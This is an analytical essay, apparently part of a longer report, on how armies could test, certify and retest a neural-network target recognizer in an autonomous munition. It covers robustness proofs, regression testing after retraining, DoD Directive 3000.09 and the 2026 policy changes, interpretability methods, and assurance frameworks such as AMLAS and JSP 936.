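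Worst-case guarantees come from formal robustness proofs, which show that no change of a stated kind can alter a network's answer. One method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can produce. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the allowed changes to the picture keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this calculation for every unit up to the output. If the lowest possible score for "tractor" is above the highest possible score for "howitzer", no allowed change can make the network report a howitzer instead of a tractor. In large networks, the ranges often become so wide that the proof fails even if the network is robust.

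Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. Engineers add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the network on each copy and take the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, it stays the same for every change to the original picture smaller than:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared brightness changes across all pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 97.7%, R is 1. Engineers can obtain this worst-case guarantee without understanding the network. They estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is based partly on test evidence and comes with a confidence level.

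The proof covers only very small changes. Changing a single pixel from black to white reaches the limit of 1. If a howitzer fills 5,000 pixels and netting changes the brightness of each by 0.1, the size of the change is 0.1 × √5,000 = 7.1, about seven times the limit. Other proofs cover a patch of limited size anywhere in the picture, or small rotations and shifts, but a decoy can differ from every picture the engineers certified.

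These proofs usually apply to one picture at a time, and they don't establish that the network's original answer was right. If the network already mistakes the bus in a picture for a howitzer, a proof may show only that it will keep making that mistake when the picture changes slightly.

Researchers have proved broader claims about experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. An engineer can specify every combination of these numbers that a requirement covers, and a program can check the whole range. Nobody knows how to do the same for the munition's camera, because it would require a mathematical description of every picture that could show a tractor, including a disguised one.

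## Keeping test evidence valid through fielding and software updates

Commanders satisfy only half of P4 by staying within the tested conditions. The munition they launch must also match the one that testers flew, and armies have good reasons to change it. If the enemy starts hanging netting in a new way, engineers will want to retrain the network to recognise howitzers under it. Every munition in storage could be running the retrained network within days, before anyone has tested it in flight.

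### How correcting one mistake can create another

Suppose testers find that the munition attacks wheeled tractors with raised loaders. In ordinary software, an engineer could add a rule for that case and often confirm by reading the code that it affects nothing else. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that it uses for every image, so it can also change how the network classifies unrelated objects.

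For example, the toy classifier from earlier could have three features and report a howitzer when the weights of the features present add up to at least 1. At first, the weights are 0.6 for a hot engine, 0.6 for a long tube and 0.3 for tracks. Engineers then add pictures of tractors with raised loaders to the training data, and retraining lowers the weight for a long tube to 0.3, raises the weight for tracks to 0.6 and leaves the weight for a hot engine unchanged.

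| Object | Features present | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer, just driven | Engine, tube, tracks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wheeled tractor, loader raised | Engine, tube | 1.2 (mistake) | 0.9 |
| Bulldozer | Engine, tracks | 0.9 | 1.2 (mistake) |

If the training pictures contain no bulldozers, the training error does not reflect the new mistake. Testers who repeat only the flights that went wrong will conclude that the engineers have solved the problem.

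Many updates do less damage than this, but engineers can't tell which ones from the size of the weight changes, because thousands of tiny changes may cancel out on one image and add up on another.

### What testers can reuse

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Depending on what the engineers changed, testers can reuse more or less of the munition's test record.

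| Change | What testers can keep | What they have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New radio software, identical network weights | Recognition results | Tests of the radio and its links to other parts |
| New confidence threshold | Stored confidence values, from which they can recalculate the errors | Some flights, because the munition will choose different objects |
| Retrained network | Pictures, labels, simulated scenes, and warhead results | All recognition results and all searches for failures |
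| New camera | Warhead results | Recognition tests, with new pictures |

Labelled pictures remain useful when the network changes, because the correct label for a picture of a tractor is the same for every network. Safdar and colleagues reported that their detector took 4.5 milliseconds per picture. At that speed, a computer could run a retrained network on a million stored pictures in 75 minutes.

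Recorded flights are harder to reuse because the old network's outputs determined their path. If the old munition dived at a howitzer after five minutes, the recording stops there. A munition with a new network that failed to detect the howitzer would have flown on, perhaps over a village, and testers have no images from that part of the flight. They need simulation or new flights to cover it.

Testers should also compare the two networks picture by picture. Suppose the old network was wrong about 200 of 5,000 pictures and the new one is wrong about 150, so accuracy rises from 96% to 97%. The new network may have corrected 120 of the old errors and made 70 new ones. A legal reviewer needs to see those 70, because if 20 of them show ambulances, the new network may be more dangerous near a hospital despite its higher accuracy.

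### How much of the record an update voids

The 299 flights without a mistake ruled out a failure probability of 1% only for the network that flew them. After retraining, the army can make the same claim only if the new network also completes 299 suitable flights, or recordings of flights, without a mistake.

Recordings lose their value if engineers use them to choose between versions. Suppose engineers try 20 retrained networks that each have a true failure probability of 1% and make mistakes independently of one another. Any one network has a 5% chance of passing all 299 recordings, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. An army therefore needs recordings that its engineers never see, and has to replace them as it uses them up.

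An army that runs ten test flights a day and updates the network every week has time for only 70 flights on each version. Even 70 flights without a mistake would rule out only failure probabilities above about 4%.

The old record can still reduce the number of new flights if someone can argue that the new network is probably no worse than the old one. In the conservative Bayesian calculation described earlier, an assessor who starts 80% sure that the network is good needs about half as many flights as one who starts 50% sure. A series of harmless updates would be a reason for greater confidence if testers measured the effect of each one.

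Engineers can also design an update so that more of the earlier test evidence stays valid. For example, they could leave the old network unchanged and add a second one that can only cancel an attack. No object is then more likely to trigger an attack than before, so the old false alarm rate remains a valid upper limit. The chance of a mistaken engagement per flight could still rise a little, because a munition that wrongly rejects a howitzer keeps searching and may attack a tractor instead.

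### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing before fielding, including against an enemy that adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour. The evidence must provide "sufficient confidence", a standard that rises with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The directive gives no figure, but it assigns a senior research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

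After initial operational testing, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any further change to the weapon to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. It calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must examine the weapon's behaviour in that state, as the director of operational testing instructs. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

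These terms are hard to apply to a retrained network. The munition's states might be searching, diving and breaking off. Retraining changes which objects make the munition go from searching to diving, but it adds no new states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires new tests when machine learning changes the operating state. The general rule about "any further changes" covers retraining more clearly, but leaves officials to decide how much testing is appropriate.

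The munition would also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, putting it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but that waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver.

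Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Fast reprogramming lets an army correct a dangerous mistake within days, but it also encourages frequent changes that make old test results obsolete.

Under one clause, designers are to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree appropriate to the possible consequences. This requires more than a test record, but it doesn't clearly require a mechanistic explanation, because the glossary doesn't define "explainable". A manufacturer could argue that good records of the training data and a plain description of the munition's behaviour are enough.

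### The revision and the defence bill

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No public copy of a revised directive had appeared by early December, so any changes to its testing provisions are unknown. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

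The memorandum helps P4 in one respect. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system US forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A manufacturer could not quietly replace the munition's network after the tests. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A test record confined to the operating envelope can't establish how the system performs outside it.

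It also set a 3 October deadline for standardised test methods, which two White House officials were to review before any publication. Some of these methods may stay classified.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the defence bill for fiscal 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would turn the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. Weapons would have to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the detail to officials.

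The Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests. In early October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that only the Senate bill included this provision and that its inclusion in the final law was undecided.

### Who would do the retesting

The Senate committee's text makes the director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Under the 2023 directive, the director's office also sets standards for collecting data after fielding and directs much of the retesting after a change. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then have to rely more on the military services that want the weapon.

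The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February. GAO also surveyed officials on ten projects, including automatic target recognition. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

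The three answers don't show that armed forces are using weapons without monitoring them. Some projects were at an early stage, some were tools for surveillance or planning, and ten selected projects can't represent all 378. But an army should decide how it will monitor a weapon before fielding it, because engineers have to design the weapon to keep the records that monitoring needs.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. Its Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust through testing and monitoring, had three of its ten authorised staff in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts during a restructuring.

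In 2024 the office issued a framework for test strategies and more detailed guidance on testing AI. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, class both as supplementary to the core instructions that programme offices follow when they buy software. They traced an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and recorded whether the rules supported each step explicitly, partially or not at all.

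The core rules gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to manage declining performance, and how to trace a model back to its data. The supplementary documents helped, but important gaps remained, and programme offices had to rely on their own interpretations. This suggests that two offices could buy similar munitions under contracts that require very different tests after retraining, although the study examined documents and doesn't show how real programmes behave.

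### The case for speed

Testing can also lead to deaths, because soldiers keep using the old network or go without the weapon while testers examine a retrained one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. According to revised US targeting doctrine quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

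A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose the army flies 20 missions a day and the current network makes a mistaken engagement on 3% of them. Suppose also that retraining has a 90% chance of reducing that rate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 20%. If retraining went well, a 30-day test delays the improvement for 600 missions and so causes 12 avoidable mistakes. If it went badly, releasing the new network at once causes 102 extra mistakes over the same 30 days, assuming nobody notices. Weighted by these probabilities, immediate release avoids 10.8 mistakes and adds 10.2, so its expected result is about the same as testing first.

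A short test is better than either. If testers fly 30 missions in three days and accept the update after no more than one mistake, the good version passes 96% of the time and the bad one 1%. The delay adds about 1.2 mistakes. A version no better than the old one would pass 77% of the time, so the army should continue the longer test while it uses the new network. The short test also can't catch a failure that happens only in conditions the testers didn't fly in.

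The Pentagon has tried something similar for counter-drone weapons. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth directed approval authorities in a memo to treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo requires officials to use relevant test results from other services and agencies, and to issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

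Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The counter-drone memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. A corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

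Moving quickly is easier to justify here than for the munition. A drone over a base may attack within minutes, and people on the base can often watch the weapon that defends them. Directive 3000.09 exempts some operator-supervised defences of bases from senior review. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer who already has good test results, but the ten-day limit would help little if the tests had left out civilian aircraft.

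Sharing results also makes sense if the system hasn't changed. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is hard to apply to a learned system, because often the only way to find out whether retraining has created a new risk is to test the new version. A safer rule would treat every change to the weights as material until regression tests showed otherwise.

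### Repeating the review or fielding in stages

An army can review the munition again after each substantial change, as the 2023 directive requires, or field it in stages and extend its use as evidence comes in.

Repeated review keeps the decision with people who can refuse approval, but it is weakest against a series of small updates. If the chance of a mistaken engagement starts at 1% and each of ten updates adds 0.3 percentage points, the chance reaches 4%, yet a test of a few hundred flights would be unlikely to detect any single increase. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, as well as with the version just before it.

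Fielding in stages produces evidence from real conditions. An army might first use the munition only over open ground with an operator confirming each target, then compare the network's choices with the operator's before allowing the munition to attack without confirmation. People on the ground would still bear the risk of the early missions, and operators may accept the network's suggestions too readily to catch its mistakes reliably.

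The two methods work best together. A lawyer could approve the first stage, specify in advance what results would justify the next one, and require a new review if the results were worse. Neither method works well for a weapon that keeps learning during use, because 1,000 munitions that each learned from their own flights would soon have 1,000 different networks, none of which had been tested.

### What combat records can show

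The army often doesn't know what it hit in combat, as the conflicting counts from Kosovo show. This limits the use of what should be the most realistic evidence.

Suppose the munition makes 1,000 attacks and analysts can identify the object in 300 of them. They find 290 howitzers and ten other things, which gives an apparent error rate of 3.3%. The true rate could be anywhere from 1%, if every unidentified object was also a howitzer, to 71%, if none was. The 3.3% would be a fair estimate only if analysts were equally likely to identify every kind of object, but a burnt-out tractor behind enemy lines may be much harder to identify than a howitzer whose ammunition explodes on camera.

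The army would learn more by choosing 100 attacks at random and investigating only those, using satellite pictures, intercepted messages and later visits to the site. If analysts identified 90 of the objects attacked and three were mistakes, the error rate among the 100 would be between 3% and 13%, depending on the ten left unidentified. Sampling adds some uncertainty, but the range is still far narrower.

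Records can also reveal a rise in the error rate even when they understate the rate itself. Suppose 10% of the munition's attacks are mistaken, and analysts recognise only 30% of those mistakes. The records will show 3%. If an update raises the true rate to 15%, the records will show 4.5%. The army would need records of about 2,500 attacks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 700 if analysts recognised every mistake. It should also use both versions over the same weeks and assign them to missions at random. Otherwise, a change of season or new enemy decoys could explain the difference.

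The Senate's proposed repository would need to include the number of launches as well as the failures, because 20 reported mistakes could come from 100 missions or 10,000. Agencies may not collect such records by default. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes an earlier GAO review of 13 AI purchases, which found that the Pentagon and other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from those purchases.

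Combat records are most useful for studying individual failures. One confirmed attack on an ambulance proves that the munition can make that mistake. If the munition transmitted its last pictures before the dive, testers can run them through every later version of the network. Without those pictures, investigators may find the ambulance but have no images to test the next version on.

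## What knowledge of mechanism adds to test results

Armed forces have approved guided missiles after far fewer live firings than the rule of three would require, because engineers could use physical models to extend the results to untested conditions. Anyone who wants to approve the munition on test results alone has to do without such a model for its network or find a substitute.

### Thirteen firings of an infrared missile

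*AIM-9X*, an article from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes tests of an American air-to-air missile that finds its target with an infrared camera. Testers had made 13 guided firings, 11 of them direct hits, and planned to reach 25 by the end of operational testing. An earlier missile, AMRAAM, had needed 166. Even 13 successes in a row would rule out only failure probabilities above about 21%.

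The testers therefore used the firings mainly to check a simulation. The manufacturer had built it from basic physics, and it ran the missile's real flight software against computed infrared targets and backgrounds. The check worked as follows:

1. Before a firing, the testers ran the simulation many times for the same launch. This gave a cloud of points where the missile might pass the target.
2. After the firing, they calculated how much of the cloud lay in less likely places than the real missile's point. This share is the tail probability, p.
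3. They repeated this for every firing. If the simulation is right, the values of p should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A standard formula, Fisher's method, combines the values from k firings into one number:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

If the simulation is correct, X for 13 firings exceeds 38.9 only 5% of the time. X would be 18.0 if every p were 0.5, but 41.8 if every p were 0.2, which would give the testers good reason to reject the simulation. The testers therefore learn more from a firing than whether the missile hit, because even a hit can count against the simulation if the missile passes through a point that is unlikely under the simulation.

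The 13 values looked spread roughly evenly, with perhaps slightly too many small ones, and IDA called them preliminary. The simulated speeds were within 3% of the real ones for 90% of about two million data points. IDA points out that a close match does not show whether the missile is any good, since testers can simulate a bad missile accurately. The live targets were old American fighters flying without pilots, but once testers trusted the simulation, they could use it to assess the missile against enemy aircraft they had no chance to fire at.

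Physics justifies much of that step. The drag on a missile, for example, is:

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × area

Air density falls from about 0.91 to 0.47 kilograms per cubic metre between altitudes of 3 km and 9 km, so drag falls by nearly half at the same speed and drag coefficient. Engineers know this before any missile flies at 9 km. They also know where to be careful, such as near the speed of sound, where the drag coefficient changes quickly.

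The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has relied on this kind of extrapolation for years. *Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*, from its report for fiscal 2004, describes a plan to fire only ten missiles of a new version and use simulation to confirm performance across the full range of conditions. If testers couldn't validate the simulation, they would have to fire more missiles. DOT&E reported in 2011 that the Navy had flown 12 missions with the SM-6, a ship-launched missile, and would use simulation to explore other engagements within the performance those flights had demonstrated.

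Missile simulations can also be wrong. DOT&E recorded deficiencies in AMRAAM's simulation during the analysis of a later software upgrade. Its *AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)* explains that a shortage of realistic targets makes simulation both more important and harder to validate. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office says live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible and people must keep checking simulations against physical tests. With a physical model, an army needs fewer trials, but it still has to run some in the conditions that matter.

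### What physics can't predict about a network

A vehicle 3 km away fills about (2.5 / 3)² = 69% as much of the picture as it does at 2.5 km. Geometry gives this figure but doesn't predict how a neural network will respond to the smaller image, so nobody could have calculated from the number of pixels how badly Safdar and colleagues' detector would do at 3 km.

Testers do not need to model the network, because they can run the network itself on simulated pictures, just as the AIM-9X simulation ran the real flight software. But the pictures still have to be accurate in the ways that affect the output. An engineer who wrote a tracking rule by hand knows what the rule uses, such as the contrast between a hot engine and the sky, and can check that the simulator gets it right. The munition's engineers have no list of what the network uses, so they cannot check the simulator in the same way.

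The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, warns that AI can respond to different features of data than a person would. It therefore advises developers to check synthetic data by how the AI processes it. It also explains that engineers can usually trace a requirement for ordinary software down to the detailed instructions that carry it out, but often cannot trace one that far in machine learning.

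The munition's test results are therefore good evidence about conditions close to those that testers sampled. The evidence weakens as conditions differ more from the sampled ones, and no equation gives the rate.

### Extrapolating, choosing tests and checking repairs

Suppose engineers could partly explain the munition's network. They find that its score for "howitzer" is:

score = 4 × (long barrel present) + 2 × (hot engine present) + remainder

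The munition attacks when the score reaches 5. The remainder is the part of the score that the engineers haven't explained, and it stayed between −1 and 1 on the test pictures. A tractor with a hot engine and no barrel-like part therefore scored at most 3, and a howitzer with both features scored at least 5.

The engineers measured the remainder only on test pictures, so they can't rely on this equation to predict scores in new conditions. If fresh snow raises the remainder to 3, the tractor scores 5 and the munition attacks. To justify a claim about untested snow, the engineers would need to know how large the remainder can become in such snow. That requires either a nearly complete account of the network or a proof that covers snow, and existing proofs for camera networks cover much smaller changes.

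Choosing tests requires much less knowledge of the mechanism, and an incomplete and sometimes mistaken account can still help. Suppose the feature that the engineers call "long barrel" also seems to respond to irrigation pipes on a trailer. The munition meets such a trailer on one mission in 1,000 and attacks it 30% of the time. In 1,000 randomly drawn flights, testers would have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one such attack. If they park a trailer of pipes on the range, they have a 97% chance of seeing one within ten flights. If the engineers' suspicion was wrong, the army has wasted ten flights.

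Engineers can also use an explanation to find out why a failure happened and whether they have corrected it. Suppose they retrain the network because it attacks tractors with raised loaders. The new network might have learned to distinguish a loader from a barrel, or it might reject anything with large rear wheels. Either version would pass a repeat of the failed flights, but the second would attack the tractor again if tall maize hid its wheels. An engineer who can identify the feature that now prevents the attack will know to test a tractor with hidden wheels.

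For this, the engineer needs an accurate account of one failure and its repair, and can leave the rest of the network unexplained. The account won't show whether retraining has caused new mistakes elsewhere, so the army still needs regression tests.

### Looking inside a vision network

Researchers have a common procedure for finding such features:

1. They run the network on a large number of pictures and record the outputs of the units in one layer.
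2. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild those outputs from a long list of features, with only a few features active for any one picture.
3. They look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.
4. They switch the feature off, or turn it up, and see whether the original network's answer changes.

The last step matters because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

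Examining a single unit of a model can reveal a weakness. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found a unit that responded to both piggy banks and written dollar signs. This suggested a way to make the model fail, and when they placed dollar signs over a picture of a dog, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. A standard accuracy test on photographs of dogs probably wouldn't have included that case. The researchers didn't need to explain the whole model to suspect the weakness, and they confirmed it with an ordinary test.

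Measurements inside a network don't always help, as Harel-Canada and colleagues found with neuron coverage. Neuron coverage only counts active units, whereas the CLIP researchers knew what their unit responded to and could link it to a particular wrong answer.

The naming step has a weakness that matters for P3, because researchers generalise from a sample of pictures when they name a feature. If the collection contains no irrigation pipes, they will call a feature "long barrel" even if it responds just as strongly to pipes. A mechanistic explanation can therefore still miss things that nobody thought to include, although switching features on and off may reveal some of them.

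Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that developers can't interpret the internal mechanisms of frontier AI systems, so evaluators mostly have to observe behaviour. The munition's network is much smaller and does only one job, which should make it easier to analyse, but a large part of it could still remain unexplained.

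### Joining test results, design facts and limits

Neither trials nor partial explanations alone are enough to support a broad claim, so safety engineers often combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument with a claim about the system, evidence for it, and reasons the evidence supports it. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

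Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building one around a learned component. They developed it at the University of York for civilian and other safety-critical systems. The main claim is always that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. For the munition, the army might claim that over open farmland, in daylight between May and September, at most 1% of flights end in a mistaken engagement. Applied to that claim, AMLAS has six stages:

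1. The people responsible for the whole weapon identify the dangers and decide what the network has to do to control them. They also supply the acceptable level of risk, which AMLAS doesn't set.
2. Engineers turn this into requirements that they can measure, such as a maximum false alarm rate for tractors at each distance.
3. They show that the training and test data cover the relevant seasons, distances and kinds of ground.
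4. They record how they built and chose the network, and why.
5. A sufficiently independent team tests it on data that the developers have never seen, including difficult cases near the edge of the envelope. If the network fails at a few isolated points, the team may need to collect more data around them.
6. Engineers install the network in the aircraft, test it there, and make sure that the weapon detects when an important assumption no longer holds.

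The last stage connects the claim to how the system is used. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector is meant for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The munition has no driver, so it would have to break off the search. A light sensor can enforce this limit even if nobody can explain the network, but engineers have to think of a limit before they can add a sensor to enforce it.

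AMLAS lets developers support a safety requirement with tests, formal proofs or both, and doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues do ask that people judge explanations where interpretability is itself a safety-related property, and that the system monitor the model's internal states for signs of error during use.

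That makes AMLAS a good model for a defender of P1, but it leaves a difficult part of the argument to its users. Developers have to show that the test platform and environment are representative enough of the platform that will operate in the field, a claim that the guidance includes in its diagram of the argument but doesn't develop. They also have to justify why their test data cover enough of the operating environment. P3 raises these questions about the munition.

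Completing the paperwork does not settle them either. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. An army could produce all 34 for the munition and still have pictures from only one range. The format's advantage is that a reviewer can find the sentence where the army says one range is enough and ask for the reasons.

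### JSP 936 and the limits of a performance standard

JSP 936 comes close to stating P1 as policy. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that people may be unable to explain how an AI system reached a particular decision, and says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing is critically important because it lets people judge overall risk even when they can't explain an individual output.

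The rest of the directive requires testers to demonstrate performance not only on average but across the operating envelope, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases. The approved envelope must be clearly defined, and someone must monitor whether the system is still inside it. Models "should" also be interpretable to a degree that suits their use, but "should" in JSP 936 means that this is recommended, not compulsory.

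Teams must also demonstrate safe behaviour when the system receives inputs from outside the envelope. This is hard to do with trials alone, because testers can sample only the outside conditions they think of. It would be much easier to demonstrate that the munition follows a rule to break off outside a mapped area than that its network behaves safely over any town.

The directive allows a comparison with whatever the AI replaces, so an army could argue that the munition is no riskier than the artillery it would otherwise fire. But even though the policy is based on performance, the army must not adopt the AI if vague requirements, lost traceability or unpredictable behaviour make assurance too risky.

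The ministry describes the directive as an aim that many projects can't yet fully meet. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, finds that the directive's duties to monitor performance and renew assurance after changes are not yet reflected in actual contracts.

### When the system itself changes in use

Richard and colleagues apply the same structure to AI agents that help run military operations. Such agents choose their own sources, use software tools and remember earlier work. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, the researchers identified eight assumptions that are less reliable for agents, including that behaviour is repeatable and that old test results stay valid. They conclude that the weak part of an assurance case for agents is usually the argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

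Their account of that argument is useful for the munition too. Test evidence comes from one version of a system, tested in particular conditions, at chosen points and with chosen measures. A reviewer can check each of these against the claim. The army should launch the same network that the testers flew, over similar ground, and the trials should have included the difficult cases. The testers should also have counted mistaken engagements instead of relying on mean average precision.

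Richard and colleagues exclude classical machine learning from their study, so their findings about agents don't apply directly to the munition's fixed network, but they would apply to an agent that recommended where to launch it. In one of their scenarios, a system passes its own conclusions from one watch officer to the next along with the original observations. The software version hasn't changed, so nobody orders a new test, but the stored conclusions now affect what the system does. A rule that requires retesting after every change to the weights would not require a test in this case.

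They find that the evidence doesn't support broad claims about how such systems will behave. Narrower claims, including claims about a bounded set of missions, remain possible if testing methods mature. Where no evidence is available, they propose making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting a date or condition on which approval expires. For the munition, approval might expire when the season changes or the enemy starts using a new decoy, and a named officer would be responsible for stopping launches.

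### How much explanation to require

One option is to require only test evidence and keep the limits on use narrow. An army can do this now, and reviewers can check whether it obeyed the limits. This approach works best where nearly everything the munition could mistake for a howitzer is also a military objective, because most of the remaining errors then only waste a weapon. Over farmland, the approach depends on people having found the conditions that affect the munition's errors.

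A second position adds partial knowledge of mechanism to test results. Engineers would look for features in the model that might cause dangerous mistakes, report them to the testers, and use the same analysis to check repairs. They could also use it to justify a stronger prior in a Bayesian calculation. However, a reviewer may be falsely reassured by a well-named feature and give it more weight than it deserves. An army can reduce that risk by using partial explanations to add tests or tighten operating limits, but never to replace a trial or to loosen those limits without support from new trials.

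Under the strictest position, no one may use the weapon until someone can explain its network. The best argument for this rule is that the network may rely on a shortcut in the target itself, such as the paint on the captured howitzers. The rule would also give people who might be harmed a justification based on more than an average. But if "explain" means describing the network well enough to predict its behavior in untested conditions, present methods can't do that for the munition, so the rule would amount to a ban for now. Supporters can accept that, particularly where an army could use a remotely piloted drone instead.

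If "explain" means explaining only part of the network, the rule needs a standard for how much may remain unexplained, and the partial explanation would have the same problem with fresh snow. Even a complete explanation wouldn't make the weapon acceptable if it showed that the network attacks tractors.
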